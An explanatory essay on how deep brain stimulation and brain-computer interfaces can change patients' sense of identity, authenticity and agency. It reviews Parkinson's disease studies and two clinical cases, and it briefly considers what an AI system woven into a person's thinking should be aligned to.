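# Brain implants that changed patients' sense of self, and what they suggest for AI that works as part of a person's thinking

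## What the implants do, and what is meant by self, authenticity and agency

Brain implants are electrical devices that surgeons place in or on the brain to record its activity, alter it, or both. Doctors use them mainly to treat illnesses that drugs no longer control well, such as Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Research teams use them to let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. Some recipients say the device changed who they are. Some say it gave them back a self that illness had taken, became part of them, or took control from them. Others report no such change.

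These reports belong to neuroethics, the field concerned with what people can do to the brain and what they know about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics*, the field began to receive significant attention with a meeting that the Dana Foundation organised in 2002.

### The devices and the person's place in the loop

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a chosen region deep in the brain. The surgeon passes a lead, a thin insulated wire with several metal contacts near its tip, through a small hole in the skull to the target. In Parkinson's disease the target is often the subthalamic nucleus, a pea-sized structure that helps regulate movement. A second wire runs under the skin of the neck to the pulse generator, a battery-powered unit that usually sits below the collarbone.

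A clinician programs the generator over a wireless link. The two settings that come up most often are amplitude, the strength of each pulse in volts or milliamperes, and frequency, the number of pulses per second (around 130 is common in Parkinson's disease). The clinician also chooses how long each pulse lasts and which contacts carry current. A stronger pulse reaches more tissue, and the circuits for movement lie close to circuits for mood and motivation, so a setting that stops a tremor may also affect how the patient feels. Lowering the amplitude often reverses such effects.

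In open-loop stimulation, the pulses continue at those settings until someone changes them. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) lists the trial and error needed to find good settings among the method's disadvantages. The generator does not respond to brain activity, so the only feedback comes from the patient, who tells the clinician how she has been so that the clinician can adjust the settings. Many patients also have a handheld controller that can switch the device off or change the strength within limits the clinician sets. This arrangement relies heavily on the patient's account of herself, which is a problem if the stimulation can affect that account.

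Closed-loop, or adaptive, stimulation devices also record brain activity. An algorithm searches the recording for a pattern that accompanies the symptom, and the generator automatically adjusts its pulses in response. The algorithm can be as simple as a threshold on one signal. Tesink and colleagues expect future devices to use machine learning both to analyse the recordings and to determine the stimulation. The patient's brain activity drives these adjustments, but she need not intend, approve or even notice them.

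An advisory device also reads the brain but does not stimulate it. In epilepsy, electrodes record continuously, an algorithm estimates whether a seizure is likely, and a unit the patient carries gives a warning. She can then take medication, sit down, call someone, or ignore the warning. Because the device leaves the decision to her, she has more formal control than with either kind of stimulator. But the warning gives her information about her own brain that she could not have got by introspection.

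A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into information or into commands for a device. Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017) note in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* that some researchers include stimulating devices such as cochlear implants and others do not. They define BCIs as devices that detect brain signals conveying an intention and translate them into commands a machine can execute. The electrodes may sit on the scalp, on the surface of the cortex or inside it. More invasive methods give a cleaner signal but carry greater risks.

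To move a cursor or robotic limb, the user typically attempts or imagines a movement while the implant records brain activity. A decoding algorithm learns which patterns of activity go with which movements, then converts new activity into motion. The user watches the result and corrects it, as people do when reaching with a hand. Speech implants work similarly. Electrodes record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx, and a decoder estimates which sounds or words the user is trying to produce, often with help from a language model that favours likely sequences of words. A computer then displays the words as text or speaks them in a synthetic voice.

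How much the user has to do varies. Burwell and colleagues distinguish active systems, in which the user must generate a certain pattern of brain activity, from evoked systems, in which she attends to one of several stimuli, and passive systems, which only record a background state such as arousal. To move a cursor or limb or to produce a voice, she normally supplies the command. According to Tesink and colleagues, a BCI that directs a prosthesis or wheelchair may require its user to form an intention, while a closed-loop stimulator, whose whole loop lies within the skull, generally requires no mental participation. Even when the user supplies the command, she does not control every step, because the machine executes an estimate of what she meant.

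### Identity and authenticity

Philosophers distinguish two senses of identity. Numerical identity is being the same individual over time, which is why a woman still has the same debts and the same children after surgery. Narrative identity is the traits, values and life story that characterise her. A patient who says that she is not the person she was usually means that her narrative identity has changed. Her complaint presupposes that she is numerically the same person, since she is comparing her present self with her own past.

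Narrative identity changes in everyone, which makes it hard to say when a change should count against a device. Some of the writers Burwell and colleagues reviewed hold that identity fluctuates naturally and that a holiday or a glass of wine can shift it. Some add that patients tend not to worry about this, because chronic illness has already changed them radically. Others take the risk more seriously and point to possible effects on personality, social identity and the body schema, which is the brain's working model of the body. According to the reviewers, the writers disagree less about whether a BCI will change identity than about whether such changes should affect the technology's development or people's access to it. Only 11 of the 42 articles in the review relied mainly on collected data such as surveys or interviews. The rest were commentaries, reviews and discussions, so relatively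 little of the evidence came from users themselves.

Illness also makes it harder to choose a baseline for judging how a stimulator has changed a patient's self. A man who has had Parkinson's disease for ten years can be compared with at least two earlier selves, the man he was before the diagnosis and the man his family knew in the month before surgery. If he seems different from how he was just before surgery, he may have become more like he was before the diagnosis.

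A desire, trait or act is authentic if it is truly the person's own, though accounts differ on what makes it so. A new trait can be as much a person's own as an old one, so a change in narrative identity does not by itself show a loss of authenticity. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a trait, a desire or a change in herself. Self-estrangement is the feeling of no longer being, or no longer recognising, oneself. A patient can endorse her new confidence and still feel unlike herself. She can also feel like herself in a state she would have rejected before the operation, and then it is unclear whether her earlier or her present judgement should count.

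### Agency and the sense of agency

Agency is the capacity to act on one's intentions. On the standard philosophical account, which Tesink and colleagues summarise, an event is an action if intentional mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes some odd cases. Suppose a man intends to pull a trigger, and the intention frightens him so much that his trembling finger fires the gun. His intention caused the shot, but he did not perform the action of pulling the trigger.

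The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who acts, and it can differ from agency itself. Tesink and colleagues give the hypothetical but plausible example of a patient with Parkinson's disease whose implant improves her movement. Her agency increases because she can do more of what she intends, but her sense of agency decreases because she feels alienated from the device and does not identify with it. A person can also feel more agency than she has. For example, a speech BCI might produce a word its user had not quite settled on, and she might hear it and take it for her own.

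This limits what any one kind of evidence can establish. An interview is good evidence about a patient's sense of agency, since she is best placed to say how acting feels to her. It is weaker evidence about her agency itself, which depends partly on causes she cannot observe. A test of how fast she walks or how accurately she steers a cursor measures part of her capacity to act, but not whether her actions feel like her own.

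### Whether a device can be part of a mind

A user who says that a device has become part of her may be describing only a feeling, but on one philosophical view the statement could also be literally true. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that things outside the skull can be parts of a person's thinking, and in some cases parts of her beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots and can rotate a shape either in imagination or on the screen by pressing a button. They then imagine a future player whose neural implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They say the implant's rotation seems clearly on a par with rotation in imagination. But the button does the same computational work as the implant, only spread across person and machine, so excluding it because it lies outside the skull assumes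 the point in dispute. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while the same turn in the mind takes about 1,000. Players also used the button to find out whether a shape would fit, not only to place it. Clark and Chalmers concluded from such cases that if a part of the world does something that everyone would accept as part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then it is part of that process. Later writers call this the parity principle.

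Clark and Chalmers' best-known case concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so they argue that he too believed this before he looked it up.

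They think four features make the case persuasive. The notebook is constantly available, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically endorses that information when he retrieves it. And the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They were less sure that this last feature is needed, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and Clark left it out when he later restated the conditions. The conditions can be met to different degrees. An address book that its owner often forgets to consult is a less clear case than Otto's notebook, and in 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

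They applied the argument to the self too. If a person's standing beliefs are part of who she is, and some of those beliefs lie outside her body, then part of her does too. Interfering with someone's surroundings might in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with her person. Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich, in *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, credit the philosopher Neil Levy with bringing this idea into neuroethics in 2007, when he treated interventions in external tools of thought as morally on a par with interventions in the brain. Critics worried that every pencil would then become a matter for medical ethics. Heinrichs and colleagues answer that two interventions can both matter morally and still differ in important ways, such as whether they require surgery.

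The main objection to the extended mind thesis is that causal coupling does not make something part of a mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa suggest that, on Clark's view, a pencil would think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They add that the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are not thereby part of the muscle. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *4E Cognition*, distinguish what makes something the kind of thing it is from what only helps it work. Having a motor is part of what makes something a car, while fuel only helps it run, and a car with an empty tank is still a car. Otto's notebook might likewise help him remember without being part of his mind.

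Adams and Aizawa reject coupling as what makes a process cognitive, and propose that the process must involve content that does not derive from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean an address because people have agreed on what such marks mean, but his thought about the museum does not get its meaning that way. They add that the brain processes information on different principles from common tools, citing consumer electronics, including cell phones, that could neither handle language nor recognise faces in changing conditions. Phones now do both, which weakens this evidence, although a machine may do the same task on different principles. Adams and Aizawa also concede that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their own criterion remains a proposal.

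Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these considerations fail to undermine the thesis, and Piredda defended the thesis again in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017). Newen and Gallagher still list the dispute over this objection as one of two major debates in the field. If coupling a device to a brain does not show that the device is part of a mind, neither does implanting it inside the skull. A stimulator would also have to do the right kind of processing, and one that delivers a fixed train of pulses seems a poor candidate, however close it is to the neurons.

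The four conditions also don't mention how the notebook feels to Otto. Clark and Chalmers deny that the experience of retrieving a belief affects whether it is a belief. On their view, a device could be part of someone's mind even if she regards it as foreign, while their critics' view allows that she could feel completely at one with a device that is not part of her mind. Patients' reports of merging with a device are therefore evidence about their experience, but they can't settle whether the device is part of their minds.

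### Alignment

A notebook is a benign example of a tool for thought because it cannot change its own entries. Heinrichs and colleagues suspect that such examples have encouraged philosophers to see these tools as mostly beneficial. Clark and Chalmers did raise a less benign case, in which someone has tampered with Otto's notebook. They asked whether Otto believes the new entry, but gave no general answer. He does not believe it if past endorsement is a condition of belief, but he does if the other three conditions are enough. An AI system that produces new suggestions or revises old ones raises the same difficulty even when nobody has tampered with it.

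An AI system is aligned if it pursues what it ought to pursue. For a system coupled to one person, that means what it ought to pursue on her behalf.

If a user experiences such a system as part of herself, it is unclear what the system should be aligned to and who can tell whether it is aligned. It could, for example, be aligned to what she wants now, what she wanted before she began using it, or what is good for her, and these may differ once the system has influenced what she wants. She is the natural judge, but because of automatic endorsement she usually accepts what the system supplies without checking it. An outside observer could check it, but would still have to learn from her which of the resulting thoughts and wishes she regards as her own.

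## Stimulation for Parkinson's disease: reports of a changed self and the dispute over them

Parkinson's disease is still the main reason for implanting a deep brain stimulator, and much of the argument about whether stimulation changes people started with Parkinson's patients.

### Better movement and strained marriages

In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 patients who received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus on both sides of the brain. They assessed them before surgery and 18 to 24 months later, using in-depth interviews and standard scales for movement, cognition, mood, quality of life and social adjustment. The operation worked by the usual medical standards. Movement improved markedly, daily activities and quality of life improved, and cognition did not change significantly. But social adjustment, meaning how a person gets on at work,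 with family and with a partner, did not improve. Marital conflicts occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had jobs before the operation went back to work. A companion report, *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease* (2006), is subtitled "the doctor is happy, the patient less so?"

One patient's partner felt lost after his operation. She said they had been a perfect couple while he was ill, but now he wanted to go out and meet new people, and she would rather have him "nice and docile" again. Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues quote her in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (2023), a review of nine interview studies. They scored each study's quality on a 30-item checklist. Schüpbach's study scored 11, while seven of the nine scored 26 or more.

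*Advance care planning in Parkinson's disease*, a later review, reports that half the couples in the study were already in crisis before surgery, and that about 42 per cent of the others developed one afterwards. The 17 couples in crisis therefore include twelve whose crisis began before the operation and five whose crisis began after it. Five new crises among twelve couples is still a lot, but the original study had no comparison group of couples who lived with the same illness for the same two years without surgery.

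Recovery itself might explain much of this. Some patients struggle to adapt from being chronically ill to being suddenly well, a problem known as the burden of normality (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2020, *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*). A partner who has spent ten years as a carer has to adapt too. A small randomised trial, *Tackling psychosocial maladjustment in Parkinson's disease patients following subthalamic deep-brain stimulation*, gives this explanation some support. Some patients took part in a psychoeducation programme, which taught them about the psychological side of the illness and its treatment, and the rest had usual care. Two years after surgery, some aspect of social adjustment was worse than before in 8 of the 10 patients with usual care but in only 1 of the 7 in the programme.

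The teaching programme didn't change where the electrodes were placed, so if the difference is real, much of the trouble probably came from adjusting to the results of surgery rather than from the pulses. But the programme may also have led patients to report side effects sooner, so that clinicians changed their stimulation settings. With 17 patients, the trial was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

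### Seventeen patients on how the change felt

Schüpbach's team mostly asked how patients' lives were going. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 patients in three Australian states about how they experienced themselves. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes and took place between one and six years after surgery. The questions covered how the illness had felt, whether patients felt more capable or more powerless since the operation, whether the device felt like part of them, and what their families had noticed.

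Four patients said Parkinson's had not intruded on their lives, and none of them reported self-estrangement after surgery. One of them, Patient 08, said, "The disease is part of me." Of the other 13, who had felt alienated by their illness, eight reported some estrangement after surgery, often intermittent, and five gave accounts too unclear to classify. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that patients who had felt more alienated by their illness felt more estranged after surgery. This may be because patients who had spent years waiting to get an old self back had something to compare the result with, unlike Patient 08.

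The counts support a weaker claim. The study sorted patients into groups without measuring how alienated or estranged they were, so it can't show that more of one goes with more of the other. If the five unclear cases count as not estranged, chance alone would put all eight estranged patients among the 13 about one time in nineteen. The patients also described their earlier attitude to the illness and their present state in the same interview, after the operation, so feeling unlike themselves may have changed how they remembered the years before surgery.

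The interviews are more useful for showing the different kinds of estrangement. Gilbert and colleagues call estrangement deteriorative when it comes with a loss of control. Patient 04, a woman in her fifties, developed mania after surgery and attempted suicide. "I can't be the real me anymore," she said. Her children told her they did not recognise her, because she was so impulsive and kept changing her mind.

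More of the patients had what Gilbert and colleagues call restorative estrangement, in which people regain abilities but misjudge them, or get much of themselves back along with something they don't recognise. Patient 09 felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc and spent two months in a wheelchair. On a day when her stimulation had gone up, Patient 07 set out on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. Patient 13 said stimulation had let him be what he was, but he also had bouts of uncontrollable emotion in which he felt he had lost his true self.

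The interviews gave little support to the idea that patients who accept the device as part of themselves feel less estranged. Most patients hardly noticed the hardware, and several spoke as if it belonged to their bodies. Patient 13, for example, said "I charged myself up this morning". Yet some of the same people had had episodes of estrangement, so a patient can be comfortable with the device but not with its effects on her.

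### The "bubble" and the replies to it

Frederic Gilbert, who led the interview study, soon also became a leading critic of others' claims about personality changes. With John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen he wrote *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), which argued that neuroethicists had come to treat such changes as an established fact. The three reviewed a literature of more than 1,535 articles for evidence of changes to personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or self. They found a growing number of theoretical papers but little evidence to support them. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21 of the review's 64 empirical papers identified changes after DBS, and that the reviewers judged only 8 of those to offer significant evidence.

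The theoretical papers relied on the same few cases, including that of a patient who reported feeling like an electric doll. That report shows that such a feeling can follow stimulation, but not how often it does. Some papers also misinterpreted their sources, citing a study of patients who had trouble readjusting to family and working life as proof that stimulation had altered their personalities. Others cited no empirical work.

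Even a well-documented change after surgery has several possible causes. One is the disease itself, which spreads through brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgement. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, give estimates of 30 to 40 per cent of patients for depression or anxiety, and 17 to 70 per cent for apathy. The disease keeps progressing after the operation, so a patient who is more withdrawn three years later might have become so without surgery.

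Some changes seen after surgery may also come from changes in medication. Levodopa and related drugs, which make up for the brain's loss of the chemical messenger dopamine, can make some patients impulsive, most notably through gambling or hypersexuality. Doctors usually reduce the dose once stimulation is working, and studies have linked the reduction to increased apathy. A man who gambled before surgery and lost interest in everything afterwards may have been reacting first to the drugs and then to the lower dose. This distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to have the operation, since the lower dose comes with it, but afterwards doctors need to know whether to change the dose or the stimulation settings.

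Kubu and colleagues, most of them at the Cleveland Clinic, largely agreed with the criticism and extended it by rereading Gilbert's interviews. Patient 07 knew that the clinic had turned her stimulation up that day and that the problem was "fixable". They classify her walk as a side effect rather than a change in personality, because psychologists define personality as a person's lasting patterns of feeling, behaviour and thought. Patient 13's outbursts might have been panic attacks or a symptom of the disease. They think exaggerated claims do harm because they may frighten patients away from a treatment that would help them.

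In one of their own studies, after DBS, patients reported significantly more control over their symptoms, the activities they cared about and their lives in general. In their pilot with 34 patients, many said that Parkinson's had changed their personality, and fewer said that DBS had. The changes they attributed to the disease were more often negative, and those they attributed to stimulation were more often positive. These patients answered questions during routine assessments at the hospital that treated them, which may have led some to speak more favorably of the treatment.

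A change can do serious harm even if it is classed as a side effect. Patient 04's mania may have been temporary and treatable, and so not a change of personality in the psychologists' sense, but she attempted suicide during it. A state that lasts a month is long enough to end a marriage or empty a bank account, and the clinic can treat it only if somebody recognises it and reports it.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in another reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality: Deflating, but not Bursting, the Bubble*. They agree that claims should be no stronger than the evidence behind them. They add that personality changes are hard to investigate and that some trial designs are better suited to studying them than others.

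Part of the dispute comes from bundling six concepts together. When Wilt and colleagues sorted the research by the aspect of personality it measured, they found very little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion or novelty-seeking change after DBS. But most of the studies were small enough to miss modest effects, and only one was a randomised trial. They found fairly consistent evidence that patients get better at pursuing their goals in work, leisure and relationships. Hardly any research covered narrative identity, but two interview studies suggested that problems with self-image and self-estrangement may be common, with some patients improving and others getting worse. A patient could therefore score the same on every trait questionnaire and still be unable to connect her life before the operation with her life after it.

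Data are still scarce. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) is a scoping review, which maps the published work on a question. It covers 2014 to 2024 and includes magnetic and other forms of stimulation as well as DBS. Of the 77 publications included, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies and 2 contained quantitative data. The search covered only work on ethics, so these numbers leave out much clinical research, but they show how little first-hand evidence the ethical discussion contains. Shaw and colleagues repeat the warnings about confounding. They don't conclude that patients' sense of self is unaffected, however, since patients often struggle to say whether their improved self is authentic or artificial.

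### Who notices the change

Most of the studies that Wilt and colleagues reviewed gathered reports only from patients. For *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno (2021) interviewed 19 patients and 17 family caregivers, partly because relatives are sometimes more sensitive than patients to the effects of the disease or its treatment.

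In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) studied 32 patients, 17 with DBS and 15 with a pump that delivers levodopa gel continuously into the intestine. Each patient and one close relative, usually the spouse, went through the same list of 44 characteristics and marked whether each had increased, decreased or stayed the same in the patient since treatment began.

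| Reported change since treatment began | DBS patients (17) | Their relatives (17) | Pump patients (15) | Their relatives (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More neuroticism (anxiety, emotional instability) | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Less conscientiousness (self-discipline, organisation) | 11 | not stated | 10 | 11 |
| Less extraversion (sociability) | 12 | 13 | not stated | not stated |

Patients and relatives mostly agreed on these traits. They disagreed significantly only about agreeableness in the DBS group, where eight patients thought they had become more helpful and empathic, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less so. (The paper's abstract gives four relatives, but its results section gives seven, which fits the percentage printed beside it.) The p-value was 0.008, but a strict correction for ten comparisons (five traits in each of two groups) would require a value below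 0.005.

The method probably overstates how many people changed. For each trait, the researchers added up the answers and counted any total other than zero as a change, so one altered answer out of eight to ten could be enough. The DBS patients were also looking back over a median of four years. The pump patients had no brain implants, yet most of their relatives also reported more neuroticism in them. Advancing disease could explain this in both groups. But the comparison is rough because the pump patients had been on their treatment for a median of only six months.

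The clearest disagreements involve patients who became impulsive or elated. In their review in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025) report that impulsivity and altered self-esteem are often more evident to caregivers than to patients. Cavallieri and colleagues give examples. One man's child said that after the operation their father handed out hugs and compliments as he never had before, bought an expensive watch and booked big holidays without asking his wife. Another gambled by telephone and told his partner that it was his own business, but she pointed out that an empty bank account would be her problem too. A third had so much energy that friends asked whether he was "switched up" that day. His wife said that he disliked having the stimulation turned down and was almost addicted to the energy.

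These men differed in their insight into the changes. The energetic husband seems to have known that he was different, and he liked it. The gambler knew what he was doing but did not accept that it was a problem. Other patients may not notice any change, which is easy to understand in mania, where feeling extremely well is part of the condition, as it was for a Dutch patient discussed in the next section. But all three accounts come from relatives, and the patients might have told them differently. Some patients do see such changes for themselves. Patient 07 recognised hers while it was happening, and another of Gilbert's patients, a man of 63 at the time of his surgery, knew that his constant activity was causing trouble with his wife.

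Relatives have a stake in what they report, too. The partner who missed her docile husband was reporting a real change, but she was complaining about its effect on her own life. Caregivers can also miss things. One told interviewers that she had answered "no" whenever the neurologist asked about changes in behaviour, and understood the question only when the behaviour appeared. Relatives also disagree about causes. One study in Cavallieri's review followed ten patients with psychiatric symptoms that doctors attributed to stimulation. Many of the spouses thought the symptoms showed the patient's "real" or "younger" personality, but those who had seen the behaviour shift when the settings changed were more likely to call it inauthentic.

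Self-report alone cannot settle the matter, because a patient who says that she has or hasn't changed is using her present standards to compare herself with the self she remembers. Stimulation may have affected that comparison by changing her mood and judgement. Her standards may also have changed for healthy reasons. Kubu and colleagues found that most patients re-ranked their treatment goals within three months of DBS. Once the worst symptom was under control, another became the top priority. A patient who then says she is no better may be judging herself by a harder standard than she did before surgery. She also cannot tell by introspection whether a new irritability comes from the stimulation, the lower dose of levodopa or the disease.

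Some of this can be tested better. Researchers can ask patients and relatives to rate the same traits before and after surgery, so nobody has to rely on memory. Kubu and colleagues have begun to follow patients this way for a year, starting from the traits the patients value most. Clinicians can also switch the stimulator off and on again. If a patient's outbursts stop and then return, the current is very likely causing them. This test would miss changes that came from years of living as a well person, because those would remain when the current stopped.

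## Two patients whose stimulation altered the judgment they used to choose it

Switching a stimulator off can help doctors find out whether the current causes a symptom, and it lets them ask the patient what he thinks of the treatment when he isn't under its influence. Doctors in the Netherlands did this with a man whose stimulation made him manic. In Germany, a man who had tried a higher setting asked for more stimulation than his illness required, and his neurologist had to decide how much weight to give the request.

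*On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making* (Meier and DSa, 2025) separates two effects that brain stimulation can have on a decision. It may determine whether the patient has the capacity to decide, or it may influence a patient who still has that capacity. The Dutch patient lost his capacity. The German patient seems to have kept his, but the stimulation may have influenced what he wanted.

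### A choice between mania and immobility

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues, describes the Dutch patient, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years after electrodes were implanted in his subthalamic nucleus, he entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. His behaviour was chaotic, he had delusions of grandeur, and he had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. He was also mentally incompetent, meaning he could not make valid decisions about his own care.

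When the doctors changed the settings, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms worsened so much that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between kept both his mind clear and his Parkinson's symptoms manageable. Earlier, a range of settings had done both, but it narrowed as the disease progressed, according to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of stimulation in psychiatry.

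That left him to choose between living in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, and living on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks acceptably. When he was not being stimulated, the doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose stimulation and the ward. He then entered a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment, as he had wished.

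The man was not manic when he chose, and he had lived in both conditions, so his choice is better evidence of what he wanted than anything he might have said while manic. But he was lying in bed with the symptoms of severe disease, and Meier and DSa list high stress among the things that can affect the capacity to decide. A man in that position might accept almost anything that let him move. Yet he would also have been bedridden in the nursing home, so he was well placed to know what he was turning down.

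### A request to be a little happier

The German patient was 33 and had suffered for many years from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, and they had worked rather well against his symptoms. When he went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik looked for the best stimulation setting. Synofzik and two co-authors published the case in 2012, and the science writer Lone Frank retells it in the Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*.

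Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, and at each one the patient rated his well-being and his anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10. At 1 volt his well-being was around 2 and his anxiety was 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his well-being reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

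The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left the patient at a roughly normal level on both measures and did not drain the battery too quickly. The next day, before going home, the patient asked for a higher voltage. He felt fine, but he thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall so that they can feel good events as good. The patient gave in. He soon stopped coming to check-ups, and the clinic lost track of him.

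Synofzik and his co-authors argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to, any more than they let patients calibrate a heart pacemaker. They objected that nobody had shown that raising someone's happiness in this way was beneficial, and that the treatment was expensive, but they did not think it was necessarily unethical. Frank replies that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own disposition.

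The argument from cost is weak in this patient's case because he already had the implant and would mainly have used up his battery sooner. The lack of evidence is a better reason for caution. His ratings at 4 volts came from a single session, and one volt more brought most of the anxiety back.

He also made his request while the device was stimulating a part of the brain that helps determine what people want. He was not euphoric at the time and had been able to say that 5 volts was too much, so he could evidently still judge his own state. But nobody could tell how much of his wish for more stimulation came from the stimulation itself.

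### What accounts of authenticity imply for the two men

Whether the choices were authentic depends on what authenticity is. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) sorts the main accounts by whether they are based on the content of a change or the process that produced it.

Many people think of the true self as a fixed core that a person discovers and then tries to live by. On this essentialist account, a change is authentic if its content fits that core. If the Dutch patient had been careful and modest all his life, his mania was inauthentic. If years of illness had hidden a cheerful temperament in the German patient, a setting that made him happier might have brought out his true self.

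It is hard to find out what the core is. Pugh cites research in which people tended to see the true self as good and moral, whether they were judging themselves or someone else. People who call a state the true self may therefore only be expressing approval of it. A neurologist who values ordinary ups and downs may see the German patient's true self at 3 volts, while the patient, tired of being anxious, sees it at 4.

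On the existentialist account, people create themselves, so a change is authentic if they identify with it or bring it about by their own decision. The philosopher David DeGrazia describes authentic self-creation as the "autonomous writing of one's self-narrative". The Dutch patient decided competently and had experienced both conditions, so by this standard his life on the ward was authentic. But choosing that life meant giving up the capacity to revise the choice. He also may not have identified with the mania, which he had to accept in order to be able to move.

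By the same standard, the German patient was trying to shape himself, and his neurologist stopped him. That conclusion holds only if his wish was autonomous. How strongly he identified with the wish can't show whether it was autonomous, because the stimulation could have strengthened that identification too.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, combine the two approaches. On their view, parts of a person's character are more or less fixed, but she can choose which to emphasize and which to play down. Even a radical change can be authentic if it makes sense in light of her relatively stable values and beliefs. They draw on the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom's work on autonomy, in which she examines whether an attitude coheres with the rest of a person's outlook.

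This account suits the Dutch case better because it can separate the man's choice from the behaviour that followed. If he had always prized physical independence, choosing the ward was authentic. His reckless spending could still be inauthentic if nothing in his earlier values explained it. The account helps less with the German patient, since almost everyone values being happier. His request for an increase fits that value, but so would a request for another increase a month later.

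The account also has trouble if stimulation changes the values themselves. Suppose the German patient had lived at 4 volts for ten years and had come to care about little except staying there. His wish to stay would then cohere with values that had been stable for a decade. Always preferring the values he held before surgery would avoid this result, but it would also mean rejecting many ordinary changes of heart.

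The philosopher Marya Schechtman looks instead at the stories through which people make sense of who they are. She argues that a story can constitute someone's identity only if it meets two constraints. The articulation constraint requires that the person be able to explain why she has adopted the story, and the reality constraint requires that the story fit the facts about human beings and their surroundings. Schechtman argues that stimulation can threaten narrative identity because a motive that comes directly from a device may have no explanation in the person's own development.

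The Dutch patient's mania probably fails both constraints, since a man with delusions of grandeur is likely to give false explanations of himself. The German patient at 4 volts would have been delighted for no particular reason, and would have struggled to connect the feeling with the rest of his life.

The philosopher Françoise Baylis replies that a patient's consent can supply the missing explanation. The Dutch patient could have said that he chose the ward so that he could move. If the German patient had got his way, he could have said that he asked for more stimulation and his doctor agreed. Both accounts would be true, but they would explain how each man came to be in his state without giving a reason for what he wanted while in it. Similarly, a man who says he bought a boat because his stimulator made him manic has correctly explained the purchase but hasn't given a reason for wanting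 a boat.

These accounts also differ over who should judge. DeGrazia gives priority to the person's own point of view, while Baylis holds that a story about oneself needs acceptance from other people. Relatives may well see a change that the patient misses, but Pugh worries that if they get too much say, a patient's decision will count as autonomous only when others approve of its content. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017), a response to the coherence account, advises families to let patients work out for themselves what shared values mean to them, because patients can feel alienated when others try to impose values on them.

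### Authenticity or autonomy

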